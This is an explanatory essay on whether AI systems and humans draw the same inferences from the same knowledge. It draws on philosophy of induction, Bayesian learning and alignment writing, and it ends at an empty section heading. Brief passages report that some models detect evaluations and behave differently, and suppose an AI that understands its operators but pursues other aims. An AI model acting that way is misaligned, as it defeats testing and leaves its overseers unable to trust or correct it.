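# Whether AI systems draw the same inferences as humans from the same knowledge

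## What it means to share knowledge and to draw the same conclusion

Most people who hear "There was an accident on the highway" conclude that traffic was worse than usual, although the sentence doesn't mention traffic. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* to illustrate conclusions that are likely but not certain. Drivers may have heard the news and avoided the road, leaving it emptier than usual, or someone may have moved the damaged cars aside within minutes. Listeners reach the likely conclusion by adding unstated facts: a highway carries many cars in a few lanes, a crash tends to block at least one lane, and drivers behind it brake. They also take "usual" to mean usual for that road at that hour.

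An inference here is a conclusion, certain or only likely, that someone draws from a fact together with background knowledge. Background knowledge is what a person or system already knows and uses to interpret the new fact, mostly without stating it. People rely on it whenever they tell someone something or ask for something. They now also give instructions in ordinary language to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This raises the questions of whether a system that has learned the same facts as a person draws the same conclusions from a new one, and whether anyone could be sure of that before the new fact turns up.

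*Bridging*, a 1975 paper by the psychologist Herbert Clark, describes how listeners fill such gaps. Someone who hears "John was murdered yesterday. The knife lay nearby" infers that the killer stabbed John. This inference requires some knowledge of knives and murders as well as English. The speaker expects the listener to have that knowledge, and the listener knows this. In principle a listener could go on adding assumptions forever, but Clark proposes that the listener takes the shortest chain of assumptions that is plausible given the speaker, the situation and the facts of the world. Listeners agree less when the speaker intended no particular inference. When Richard Nixon said "I am not a crook", most listeners, on Clark's account, began by inferring that Nixon must think people suspected him, but then stopped at many different points.

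Sharing knowledge can also mean more than having the same facts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines common ground as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that people believe they share. If two friends each happen to expect a meeting at the British Museum at noon, they have common ground only if each also believes that they both expect it. Some common ground comes from experiences that particular people have shared, and some from membership in a community, such as pediatricians or San Franciscans. Ordinary sentences depend on it. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* is "She did it", which makes little sense until the speakers have settled who "she" is and what "it" refers to. So a system could hold every fact that its user holds and still misjudge which of them the user is relying on.

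Computer scientists have used a match with human inference as a test of understanding before. *Using Answer Set Programming in an Inference-Based approach to Natural Language Semantics* describes a program that reads short accident reports, written in French by people involved and addressed to their insurers. By the researchers' criterion, the program understands a report if it finds the same cause as an ordinary human reader. A related paper by Nouioua, *Why did the accident happen?*, gives the case of a driver who had stopped at a stop sign when another vehicle struck from behind. To find the cause, a reader needs to know what normally happens on a road, which the report leaves out. The researchers wrote their program's inference rules by hand from a sample of 60 reports. Agreement with human readers on those 60 would be encouraging, but it would not show whether the program would also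 agree with them on new reports.

### Three kinds of match

A person and a system can match in their predictions, inferences or concepts. Suppose an engineer and a clerk both forecast delays on the same stretch of highway. The engineer thinks about lanes, braking distances and the number of cars per minute. The clerk has noticed that delays follow whenever the local radio station interrupts its music. Their forecasts agree for a year, so they match in their predictions, meaning that they expect the same observations.

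Then a truck overturns at night, when the station is off the air. The engineer forecasts a delay and the clerk does not. Their forecasts had been identical for a year, but to make the same inferences they would also have to draw the same conclusions in new cases. Many different methods can give the same answers on a limited set of cases, and it is impossible to tell from those answers which method produced them.

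Suppose the clerk now adds notes for nights, snow and holidays until the two agree on every new case anyone thinks to try. Their concepts still don't match, because the clerk has no notion of how much traffic a lane can carry. The difference will show if someone asks whether a fourth lane would help. Even people who share concepts can draw different inferences. Two engineers with the same concepts will disagree about tonight's accident if only one of them knows that the road has a wide shoulder where the police can push the truck.

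When people give a system a fact or an instruction, they want the system to interpret it as they would, including what it implies. This mainly requires the system to draw the same inferences they would. Predictions are easier to check than inferences, and concepts matter because they affect cases that nobody has tried yet.

### Understanding and motive

A passenger tells a taxi driver that there was an accident on the highway. The driver understands that the passenger wants another route but stays on the highway because the meter is running. Another driver, new to the city and eager to please, takes the same remark for small talk and also stays on the highway. Both passengers arrive late, but only the second driver failed to infer what the passenger meant.

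An AI system may infer exactly what people meant and still not act on it, if its training has given it some other aim. So bad conduct is not in itself evidence of a misunderstanding, and a system with excellent understanding may still be unsafe. Whether people and machines draw the same inferences is a question about understanding. A separate literature addresses what systems do with correct inferences.

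### How a language model acquires knowledge

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. Nearly all current language models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a neural network as layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, or weight. The network gets its knowledge from training, which adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, rather than from programmers writing it in.

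A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes the procedure in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models whose data and code the team has published. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "There was an accident on the highway and traffic was", the largest model assigns a probability to each of the 250,624 tokens in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this step across about 15 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 32 to 33 trillion tokens for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A model can learn that accidents slow traffic without anyone entering that as a rule, because writers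 often mention the two together and weights that reflect the connection predict their sentences better.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights again. Developers may supply example answers for the network to imitate. They may also let the network try a task and reward good results, which is called reinforcement learning. The K2 Team, for instance, placed models in environments such as a search engine or a simulated customer, used a program to score the outcome, and adjusted the weights to favor what worked.

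In in-context learning, the model uses information in its prompt, the text it responds to, and its weights do not change. If the prompt mentions that the city closed the highway for repairs on Monday, a model can conclude that an accident there on Tuesday made little difference to traffic. Prompts can be very long, and DeepSeek's two models accept up to a million tokens, but the fact is available only while it is in the prompt. "The model knows that the highway is closed" can therefore describe quite different states, depending on whether the fact came from pretraining, fine-tuning or the prompt.

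### Representations and inductive bias

A network encodes a word or an idea as an internal state called a representation. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the representation of a token is a list of 6,144 numbers, which the network recomputes at each of 61 layers. Usually the whole pattern of numbers, rather than any single number, represents a concept such as traffic or accidents. The pattern depends on context, so "highway" after "an accident on the" gets a different list from "highway" in a sentence about holiday photographs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that early layers of a network that processes images may respond to edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Training produces these features without anyone choosing them, which is one reason to doubt that they must match human concepts.

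Training data alone do not determine what a network will do in a new case. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on both the straight line y = x and the curve y = x³ − 3x² + 3x, but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. Someone who has seen only the three points has no evidence against either. Infinitely many other curves also fit the points, though most people would draw the straight line.

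A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one such extension over others that fit equally well. Its generalization is how it extends what it was taught to cases it was not taught. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows how to build in a mild inductive bias. The learner may use any power of x, but each coefficient adds a penalty that grows with the power. One version of the total penalty is the sum of γʲ·wⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is a number greater than 1. With γ = 2, the penalty is 2 for the straight line and 62 for the curve above, so of these two the learner keeps the line. A learner with a different penalty could keep the curve after the same lesson.

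A language model's bias toward some hypotheses over others comes from the design of the network and the details of training as well as from any explicit penalty, and it is much harder to write down. The mathematical theory describes such preferences as a prior, the probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the data. If people and networks have different biases, they can draw different conclusions from the same facts without either being wrong about the facts.

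### How people acquire knowledge

People learn about accidents and traffic differently. They can be hurt by cars, they have sat bored in the back seat during a jam, and other people have answered their questions. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) contrasts the text completion and artificial rewards used to train models with the constant interaction with other speakers that benefits children. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly points out that chatbots lack parents, hometowns and hobbies, so they have fewer grounds for assuming what they share with the person they are talking to.

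The amount of language also differs. Children hear at most about 30 to 40 million words by age three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). By about age 12 the total is roughly 100 million, the estimate on which the training text in *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) is based. Counting a token as about one word, DeepSeek's models were trained on about 300,000 times as much.

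Children also learn more from each word they hear as they grow. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after a handful of mentions at the zoo. Frank fitted a growth model to vocabulary reports on 1,841 children. An exponent of 1 means that each new stretch of experience counts as much as the last, and a higher exponent means that it counts more. The estimates for children ran from 10.6 to 13.3, while those for small language models trained on speech to children clustered around 1. The study relies on parents' reports and statistical fit, so it describes the difference but doesn't establish its cause.

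In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small models on transcripts of what children in 20 families heard and said at home. A model trained on all the transcripts together chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 67 percent of the time. It scored 50 percent on a test of basic world knowledge, the same as guessing. This is weak evidence because the transcripts contain far less speech than a child hears over several years, but it fits the common view that children learn about the physical world largely by looking at things and handling them.

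Humans and AI systems can draw the same inferences even if they acquired their knowledge in different ways. A person who has never driven, for example, can still work out how an accident affects traffic. But how they learned doesn't guarantee that their inferences will match, so this has to be checked.

### A guarantee and a good record

Most of what people know about AI systems is a record, meaning a tally of how a system did on cases that people have already checked. A guarantee is an assurance that someone gives before a new case arises, with reasons that cover that case.

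A model that answers one version of a question correctly may fail on a close variant that requires no new knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When passing a group required answering all four variants correctly on each of four tries, the average fell to 85.8 percent. The questions were ones that earlier models sometimes got wrong, so this result probably overstates how often models fail in everyday use. People also make mistakes on such questions, and individual human answers to the original question in each group were right 90.8 percent of the time.

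Mathematics does offer some assurances in advance. One that Wilson presents concerns a rule h that a learner has picked up from n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Here R̂(h) is the average error observed on the examples, R(h) is the expected error on further cases from the same source, Δ is the range of possible error on one case, and P(h) is the rule's prior weight. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong (Δ = 1), the rule has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, there are a million examples, and δ is 0.01. Then the expected error exceeds the observed error by at most about 1.9 percentage points.

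This guarantee is real but limited. It applies to an average, so a rule could meet the bound and still make all its errors on accidents at night. It also requires that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, but people most want assurance about situations unlike those already tested. A system may also behave differently in use than in testing. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behavior accordingly.

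People also have no guarantee that another person will draw the same conclusion they would. But a speaker who mentions the accident has years of experience with other listeners and can explain further if the reply is puzzling. The speaker also assumes, usually without thinking about it, that the listener's mind works much like their own.

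## The argument that human agreement rests on a shared kind of brain

Speakers who assume that a listener's mind works like their own are usually right if the listener is human. Some early writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, expected this assumption to fail for machines. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, uses the example of a punch in the nose to illustrate the problem.

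A person who takes a punch knows at once that someone meant to hurt them. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a young AI that notices only that a fist hit its nose and did some damage. The causes included the attacker's motive, the path of the fist and where the AI was standing. The AI knows too little about people to change the motive, but it can choose where it stands, so it decides to stand somewhere else next time. A slightly more experienced AI realizes that the fist would follow it, and asks the attacker whether the punch served some purpose and whether the AI should sometimes punch itself.

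In another example, an AI runs a city's traffic and needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory. Someone who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI can tell that it now has too little memory and that traffic will suffer. But it has no particular reason to conclude that the person wanted to hurt the AI rather than its memory or the city's traffic. A human bystander with the same facts would immediately see the removal as a personal attack on the AI.

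Yudkowsky (2006) gave the general argument in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Oxford University Press published in 2008. Every powerful intelligence that our ancestors met was another human, so they evolved to understand others by putting themselves in their place. This works for predicting people and misleads for anything else. Two blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote a day apart in June 2008, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* and *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, explain why human minds are alike and why artificial ones might not be. Applied to instructions, the argument has four premises:

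1. People work out what others think and mean largely by consulting their own minds.
2. This succeeds because evolution gave all humans nearly the same brain design.
3. An engineered mind need not have that design.
4. A mind without that design cannot reliably fill in what people leave unstated.

If all four hold, people can't count on an AI system to interpret an instruction as they would. Yudkowsky states the first three explicitly but only implies the fourth, since these texts are mostly about people misjudging AI, and the question here is whether an AI would misjudge people.

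### Consulting one's own mind

People seem to apply a human model to other minds without intending to. Yudkowsky's chapter describes an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once. But when they retold stories in which God saves someone from drowning, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a computer whose sensors covered every square centimeter of the earth, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

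The experiment shows people imagining nonhuman minds as human. It doesn't show that they understand other humans the same way, and philosophers disagree about whether they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy examines the contention that empathy is the main way of knowing other minds, and discusses possible limits on grasping another person's experience. A rival view is that people rely on general knowledge of how others behave, which they learn much as they learn anything else. For example, a driver with normal color vision can learn that a color-blind passenger tells traffic lights apart by position, and predict that a light mounted sideways will cause trouble. Most people probably use both methods. The second matters for AI because a system could learn about people without having a human mind to use as a model.

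### Why human brains are alike

The case for a shared brain design comes from genetics. A complex adaptation such as an eye needs many genes that work together. If it needs ten genes and each is present, independently, in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 has the whole set. Sexual reproduction reshuffles the genes in every generation, so even that individual is unlikely to pass the set on. *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, a 1990 paper by the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides, uses this point to explain how a universal human nature can exist although every person is genetically unique.

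A complex adaptation has to spread one gene at a time. A gene that helps only in combination with another gives little advantage until the other is common, so by the time an adaptation depends on dozens of genes, nearly everyone has it. Robins differ in how smooth their feathers are, but they all have wings. Yudkowsky concludes in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* that people must be "very nearly clones", apart from some differences between the sexes.

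Commenters on the post found gaps in this reasoning. One pointed out that a gene can spread while another gene it depends on is still fairly rare. If 20 percent of the population has the second gene, and the first does no harm without it, the first gene's average advantage is a fifth of what it would be if everyone had the second, which may still be enough for it to spread. Selection can also keep several variants in a population when each does best while it is rare. Another commenter suspected that some personality differences persist this way, and noted that perhaps 2 percent of people can't recognize faces but hide it well.

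These objections show that "nearly clones" is too strong, but humans still share far more brain structure with one another than with any computer. A bigger limitation is that people need shared knowledge as well as a shared brain design to reach the same conclusions, and the genetic argument covers only the brain design. A villager from the year 1300 had a brain much like ours but would infer nothing about traffic from an accident on the highway. Yudkowsky, replying to a reader, agreed that the genetic argument doesn't apply to ideas and artifacts, because people can change many parts of them at once.

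### How far an engineered mind could differ

Designers who can change many parts at once could in principle build minds very unlike ours. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky pictures a map of all possible minds on which humanity is a tiny dot. He writes that any two AI designs "might be less similar to each other than you are ...", since people and petunias at least share some molecular machinery from a common ancestor. About 2 to the power of a trillion minds could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. Each of them is another chance for a claim about all of those minds to be false, or for a claim about at least one of them to be true.

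This is enough to support the premise that an engineered mind need not share the human design, but it doesn't establish how likely an actual one is to differ much. Nearly all possible strings of a million letters are gibberish, yet nearly every book in a shop makes sense, because authors don't pick strings at random, and engineers don't pick minds at random either. Yudkowsky advises in the post against generalizing over all possible minds, and that applies to "every AI will misunderstand us" as much as to "every AI will understand us".

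Engineers, like evolution, usually modify existing designs, try out the result and adjust it, so new systems tend to resemble earlier ones. K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4, for example, come from research groups in different countries, but both learned by predicting tokens. Two AIs from the same decade are therefore unlikely to differ as much as a person and a plant. But engineers mostly inherit designs from earlier engineering, so their systems could all resemble one another and still be very different from human minds.

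### Learning from human text

Training makes current AI systems more likely to draw human inferences. People wrote much of the text that language models learn from, and that text reflects the inferences they had drawn. A model that learns to predict their sentences learns to predict those inferences too. Yudkowsky's imaginary AI with the sore nose had no comparable training. This training is the strongest reason to expect current models and people to agree on inferences as well as facts.

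Yudkowsky anticipated some of this in 2001, writing that a real AI would probably have read archives of the internet and come across thousands or even millions of hints that people punch back. Yudkowsky cautioned in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve "punch back" from human literature, but an AI so insensitive to context might just as easily start choking the attacker, or cry and complain of being unloved. Reading about all these responses isn't enough to know which one suits the occasion. The best models that Kelly and colleagues tested are far past this stage, although they were less reliable across close variants of a question.

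Text also has gaps because, on Yudkowsky's argument, people forget to mention what everybody shares. An anthropologist who visits an unfamiliar tribe doesn't report that its members eat and breathe. If human inferences depend on assumptions so common that nobody writes them down, a system that learns from writing might miss them. However, unstated assumptions still affect what people write. Few authors explain that drivers would rather not hit the car in front, but descriptions of braking make more sense on that assumption, so a learner that adopts it will predict the text better. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the unwritten background a model recovers this way.

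### Understanding people without being like them

A system very unlike a human could still fill in what people leave unstated, unless doing so requires the design of the human brain. Chess gives a reason to doubt that it does. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall a 1996 game in which IBM's computer Deep Blue gave up a pawn against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had found it without his feel for pawn structure, by searching through an enormous number of positions with only a crude way of judging each one. An interpretation of an instruction is harder to check than a chess move, though, because whether it is correct depends on what the speaker meant. A system that works differently from people therefore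 has to learn from them what counts as a correct answer.

A system could also predict people the way it would predict the weather, without imagining itself in anyone's place. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this would work for a capable AI. They write that an AI good enough at predicting the world will know exactly what its operators meant, and they fear that it won't care. So the argument's best-known proponent doesn't expect very capable systems to misread instructions. The argument would then apply only to less capable systems and to cases where the operators' meaning isn't settled.

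Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that today's language models lack what human judgment requires. They divide judgment into seven stages and find a difference between people and models at each. In their account, models start from text split into tokens, whereas people start from perception and social contact and take in whole situations. Models also have no lived experience, goals, emotions or stake in their judgments, and they rely on statistical associations instead of reasoning about causes or noticing when they are unsure.

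One of the paper's examples is the threat "say that again and see what happens", which a model might take as a neutral remark because it can't hear the tone of voice. A person reading the transcript can't hear it either but would still recognize the threat, presumably from experience with similar ones. Tests could show whether a model can do the same after reading about threats. The paper acknowledges that recent models have become better at detecting sarcasm and emotional tone, but still rates them below people.

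Quattrociocchi and colleagues start their broader case from the fact that a language model produces text by choosing among probable next tokens. They infer that the model tracks only which words tend to follow which and has no picture of the world. That doesn't follow, because the probabilities are the network's output and don't show how the network computes them. A weather forecaster also gives probabilities, which may come from a physical model of the atmosphere or from a record of how often it rained in the past.

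Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that their concern applies even where a model's answers are accurate, so they accept that different processes can reach the same conclusions. The differences they list still affect how much we can infer from a good record. The engineer and the clerk who forecast traffic used different methods and agreed for a year, until a truck overturned at night. If a person and a model also reach their answers by different processes, their past agreement is weaker evidence that they will agree on a new kind of case.

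### Concepts without a counterpart

In 2022, Yudkowsky made the more radical claim that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". The alignment researcher John Wentworth quotes this in his 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically correct. He thinks it more likely that most human concepts translate into a strong AI's internal terms, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis.

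Yudkowsky's reply under the post is much milder than the 2022 statement. Yudkowsky writes that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences for concepts that involve possible actions, and the largest for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". People call something easy if it takes little effort, but an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort and might instead sort problems by the methods that solve them. On this view, a system could agree with its user about the crash, the lanes and the length of the jam, but still misinterpret a request for an easy way home. However, a model trained on human text has seen the word "easy" in many settings and could learn how people apply it without making an effort itself. Yudkowsky also allows that this concept may be general enough for an AI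 to have.

The problem could arise even with familiar concepts, because what a thought leads to depends on the rest of the mind. A driver who thinks "the highway is blocked" looks for another route because the driver also wants to get home, dislikes waiting and knows that dinner is at seven. Other people can follow this because they have similar wants and habits. If an AI had the same thought but very different aims and habits, an observer couldn't tell from the thought alone what the AI would conclude next. Observers could learn the AI's patterns from experience, but those patterns might not hold on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. This would matter less where accepted rules determine the right conclusion for any mind, as in a mathematical proof.

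In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a mismatch that could arise from an AI's greater ability, even if the AI wants to help. Humans can't give an example of an option they couldn't think of, so he imagines humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on huge farms to have more to kill. The ants can't object because they have no concept of a farm. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognize. They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In a third, a council debates what ants would want if they understood physics, and its engineers accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light so that those ants can watch other colonies develop.

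The ants have no wishes about space travel, so there is no correct interpretation for the council to miss. An AI whose options were that far beyond human concepts could know everything people had meant and still find that it didn't cover the case. Conitzer admits that the analogy is imperfect, since ants didn't create humans, and that it wouldn't apply if, for instance, an AI turned out to be only moderately more capable than people or a shallow imitator of them. People, unlike ants, can also ask for explanations. Conitzer doubts that explanations would always be enough, and points to how little progress people have made in a century toward an intuitive understanding of quantum physics. The analogy is a warning about a possible future AI, and has little bearing on a present-day system that reads about an accident on the highway.

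### Building minds like ours on purpose

If a shared design makes people predictable to one another, engineers could try to build AI with a similar design. In *Minds Like Ours*, the summary of a talk for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Shanahan proposes making AI human-like as well as human-level, most obviously by modeling its architecture on the human brain. Shanahan argues that an AI designed from first principles would pursue its goals in ways that are hard to predict. But an AI capable of empathy might also be capable of suffering, and Shanahan asks whether anyone really wants to create one. A copy of the brain's architecture would also not have grown up anywhere, so its makers would still have to supply the background knowledge that the villager from 1300 lacked.

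In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues reject the goal of replicating humans and call the standard arguments for it morally unacceptable. They want AI to complement people instead. They also put empathy and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, at the center of AI research. Their program therefore works only if a system can understand people without being a copy of one.

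Because people share a brain design, there is reason to expect, even before testing, that two people will draw similar conclusions from similar knowledge. That reason doesn't apply to a system with a different design, even if it has the same facts. Confidence that its conclusions will match has to come from how it was trained or how it has performed. The argument doesn't establish that mismatches are likely or large. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Daniel Kokotajlo observed that humans also differ from one another, so the contrast with AI is a matter of degree. He asked how much difference is too much, a question that neither the genetics nor the size of the design space can settle.

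## Why facts alone do not settle what follows from them

A person and a machine could have the same facts and draw different conclusions without either making a mistake. For example, a straight line and a curve can both pass through the same three points. Philosophers have found similar gaps between facts and conclusions in prediction, arithmetic, logical deduction and judgments of which facts matter. Their arguments mostly don't depend on how a mind is built, so they apply to two people as much as to a person and a machine.

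### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far has been green, so most people conclude that the next one will be green too. Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the observations alone don't support this conclusion any more than a very different one.

A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future date t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are green, and because t hasn't arrived, they are all grue as well. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, the ones that people first examine after t will be blue. This doesn't require any emerald to change color, only that the ones examined later differ from the ones examined earlier.

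Goodman used a second word, "bleen", to answer the objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a date. A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green": a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. So whether a word needs a date in its definition depends on which words the speaker started with.

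### Two learners who see the same emeralds

Suppose two learners, Ruth and Omar, consider only two hypotheses. G is that all emeralds are green. H is that emeralds are green if someone first examines them before t, and blue otherwise. Ruth starts out giving G odds of 99 to 1 over H, and Omar gives it odds of 1 to 99. Both then update by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. It multiplies the old odds by how much more probable one hypothesis made the observation E than the other did:

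P(G | E) / P(H | E) = [P(G) / P(H)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | H)].

Before t, both hypotheses give a green emerald a probability of 1, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. After a million green emeralds, Ruth's odds are still 99 to 1 and Omar's are still 1 to 99. For the first emerald after t, Ruth expects green with a probability of 0.99 and Omar expects blue with a probability of 0.99. They have seen the same emeralds and applied the rule correctly, so their predictions differ only because their priors do.

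Someone who compared their forecasts before t would have found no difference, because each of them was certain that the next emerald would be green. They could have agreed on a million tests in a row and still made opposite predictions once t arrived.

### What more evidence can guarantee

Ruth and Omar stop disagreeing as soon as they see an emerald first examined after t. If it is green, both become certain of G, because H gave that observation a probability of 0. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a similar result for a large class of learners in 1962.

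Let P and Q be the probabilities that two learners give to everything they might observe in an endless sequence x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The theorem requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that any event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. Then, with probability 1 according to Q,

sup over A of |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0 as n → ∞.

Here A is any event in the future of the sequence, and "sup" is the largest disagreement about any such event. So the two learners' forecasts of everything still to come grow arbitrarily close. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, if the condition also holds with P and Q exchanged, both learners can be sure in advance that their forecasts will converge in this way. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe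 the condition as agreement on which events are possible. Ruth and Omar meet this condition because each gives both hypotheses some chance.

The condition is stricter than it sounds. A third learner, Ines, is sure that emeralds will eventually turn blue and stay blue. She gives a probability of 1/2 to the change coming with the first emerald, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so she gives "green forever" a probability of 0. Ines considers any finite run of green emeralds possible, but after n of them, her probability that the next one is blue is (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ divided by (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1/2. Even after a million green emeralds, she thinks the next is as likely to be blue as green. If she had reserved 1 percent for "green forever" and reduced the other probabilities in proportion, she would have been about 91 percent sure of it after ten green emeralds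 and more than 99.9 percent sure after twenty.

Even when the condition holds, the theorem puts no limit on how long the learners will take to agree. For any number of observations, there could be a pair like Ruth and Omar who meet the condition and still disagree after that many. The theorem is therefore of little use to a person who has to give an instruction today. It also assumes that both learners see the same sequence of observations and keep updating on it, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it.

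Learners can also agree on observations without sharing concepts. A learner might think in terms of grue and bleen and give odds of 99 to 1 that emeralds are grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. This is Ruth's favorite hypothesis in different words, so the two will agree about every emerald even though they sort the world differently. W. V. Quine's argument that translation is indeterminate and newer theorems about latent variables concern differences of this kind.

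### Natural properties and simplicity

Most people feel that Omar's starting odds are worse than Ruth's, not just different. The philosopher David Lewis offered a reason in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that some properties are more natural than others because the things that have them really resemble one another. Green things reflect similar light. A green emerald found this year and a blue one found after t are both grue, but they resemble each other no more than any green and blue stones do.

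If Lewis is right, there is a fact about which prior is better, but that doesn't give a learner the better prior. Omar can't learn from his observations before t that greenness is the more natural property, and he would benefit from its being more natural only if he already favored natural properties. Lewis's view still gives some reason to hope that humans and AI systems will agree. If natural properties are the ones that support good predictions, then both evolution and the training of networks should favor learners that use them, at least in the cases that affected survival or training.

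Another common answer is that learners should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. One exact version of this rule halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. If H takes seven more bits than G because it mentions a date, the prior odds for G over H are 128 to 1, which is close to Ruth's prior. But in a language whose basic terms are grue and bleen, G needs the date instead, and the same rule gives odds close to Omar's.

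Mathematicians have shown that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But that limit can be large, and here a difference of seven bits in either direction was enough to produce opposite predictions.

Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in many past predictions that came true. Entrenchment is a fact about a community's habits rather than about emeralds, so it would not help a visitor with no access to those habits. But a language model has a great deal of access to them, because it learns from text in which people constantly call things green and expect them to stay green, and hardly anyone but philosophers mentions grue.

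Neural networks also tend toward simplicity on their own. Wilson argues that large networks combine great flexibility with a bias toward simple solutions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues reported in 2023 that even untrained language models with random weights tend to produce simple sequences. This makes it unlikely that a network shown only green emeralds would start predicting blue ones on some arbitrary date. The bias is less useful for predicting what a network will infer when two hypotheses are both fairly simple and people happen to find one of them more obvious.

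Dreyfus and Dreyfus raised this problem for neural networks in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). Everyone agreed that a network should generalize from its examples to new inputs of the same type, but the examples can fit more than one definition of that type. If a network gives an unexpected answer, its designer will say it failed to generalize. One could equally conclude that it had been using a different definition all along. Dreyfus and Dreyfus compare this to the number sequences in intelligence tests, which always have more than one possible continuation. After 2, 4, 8, for instance, a person who doubles each number writes 16, and a person who adds 2, then 4, then 6 writes 14. The tests still work because most people share a sense of which answer is reasonable.

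Designers can avoid the ambiguity by building a network that can learn only certain generalizations, so that enough examples rule out all but one. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accept that this works for toy problems. They object that the network then has only the common sense its designer built in for that setting, and can't adapt when a different setting calls for a different generalization.

### No free lunch

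The mathematician David Wolpert proved in 1996 that no way of learning is better than any other in every possible world. To see why, suppose evenings on the highway differ only in whether it is raining, whether it is a holiday, and whether there has been an accident. That makes eight kinds of evening. A learner has seen six of them, knows which had delays, and must predict whether the other two will have them.

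The two remaining kinds of evening could turn out in four ways: both delayed, neither delayed, only the first, or only the second. Whatever the learner forecasts, in one case it will be right about both, in two cases about only one, and in one case about neither. On average it gets one out of two right, the same as tossing a coin would. Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem extends this to learning in general. If every possible relation between inputs and answers is equally likely, all learning methods have the same expected error on cases they haven't seen.

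The theorem depends heavily on that assumption. If every relation were equally likely, the six evenings would contain no information about the other two, and an accident would make a delay no more probable than a clear road would. The actual world is far more regular, so some methods do work better in it, and the theorem is consistent with the success of both people and neural networks. It implies that they succeed because their biases suit the world they learn about, which is a reason to expect some overlap between the biases of people and of capable machines. The overlap need not be complete, because different priors can suit the world equally well, as Ruth's and Omar's did until t.

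### Plus and quus

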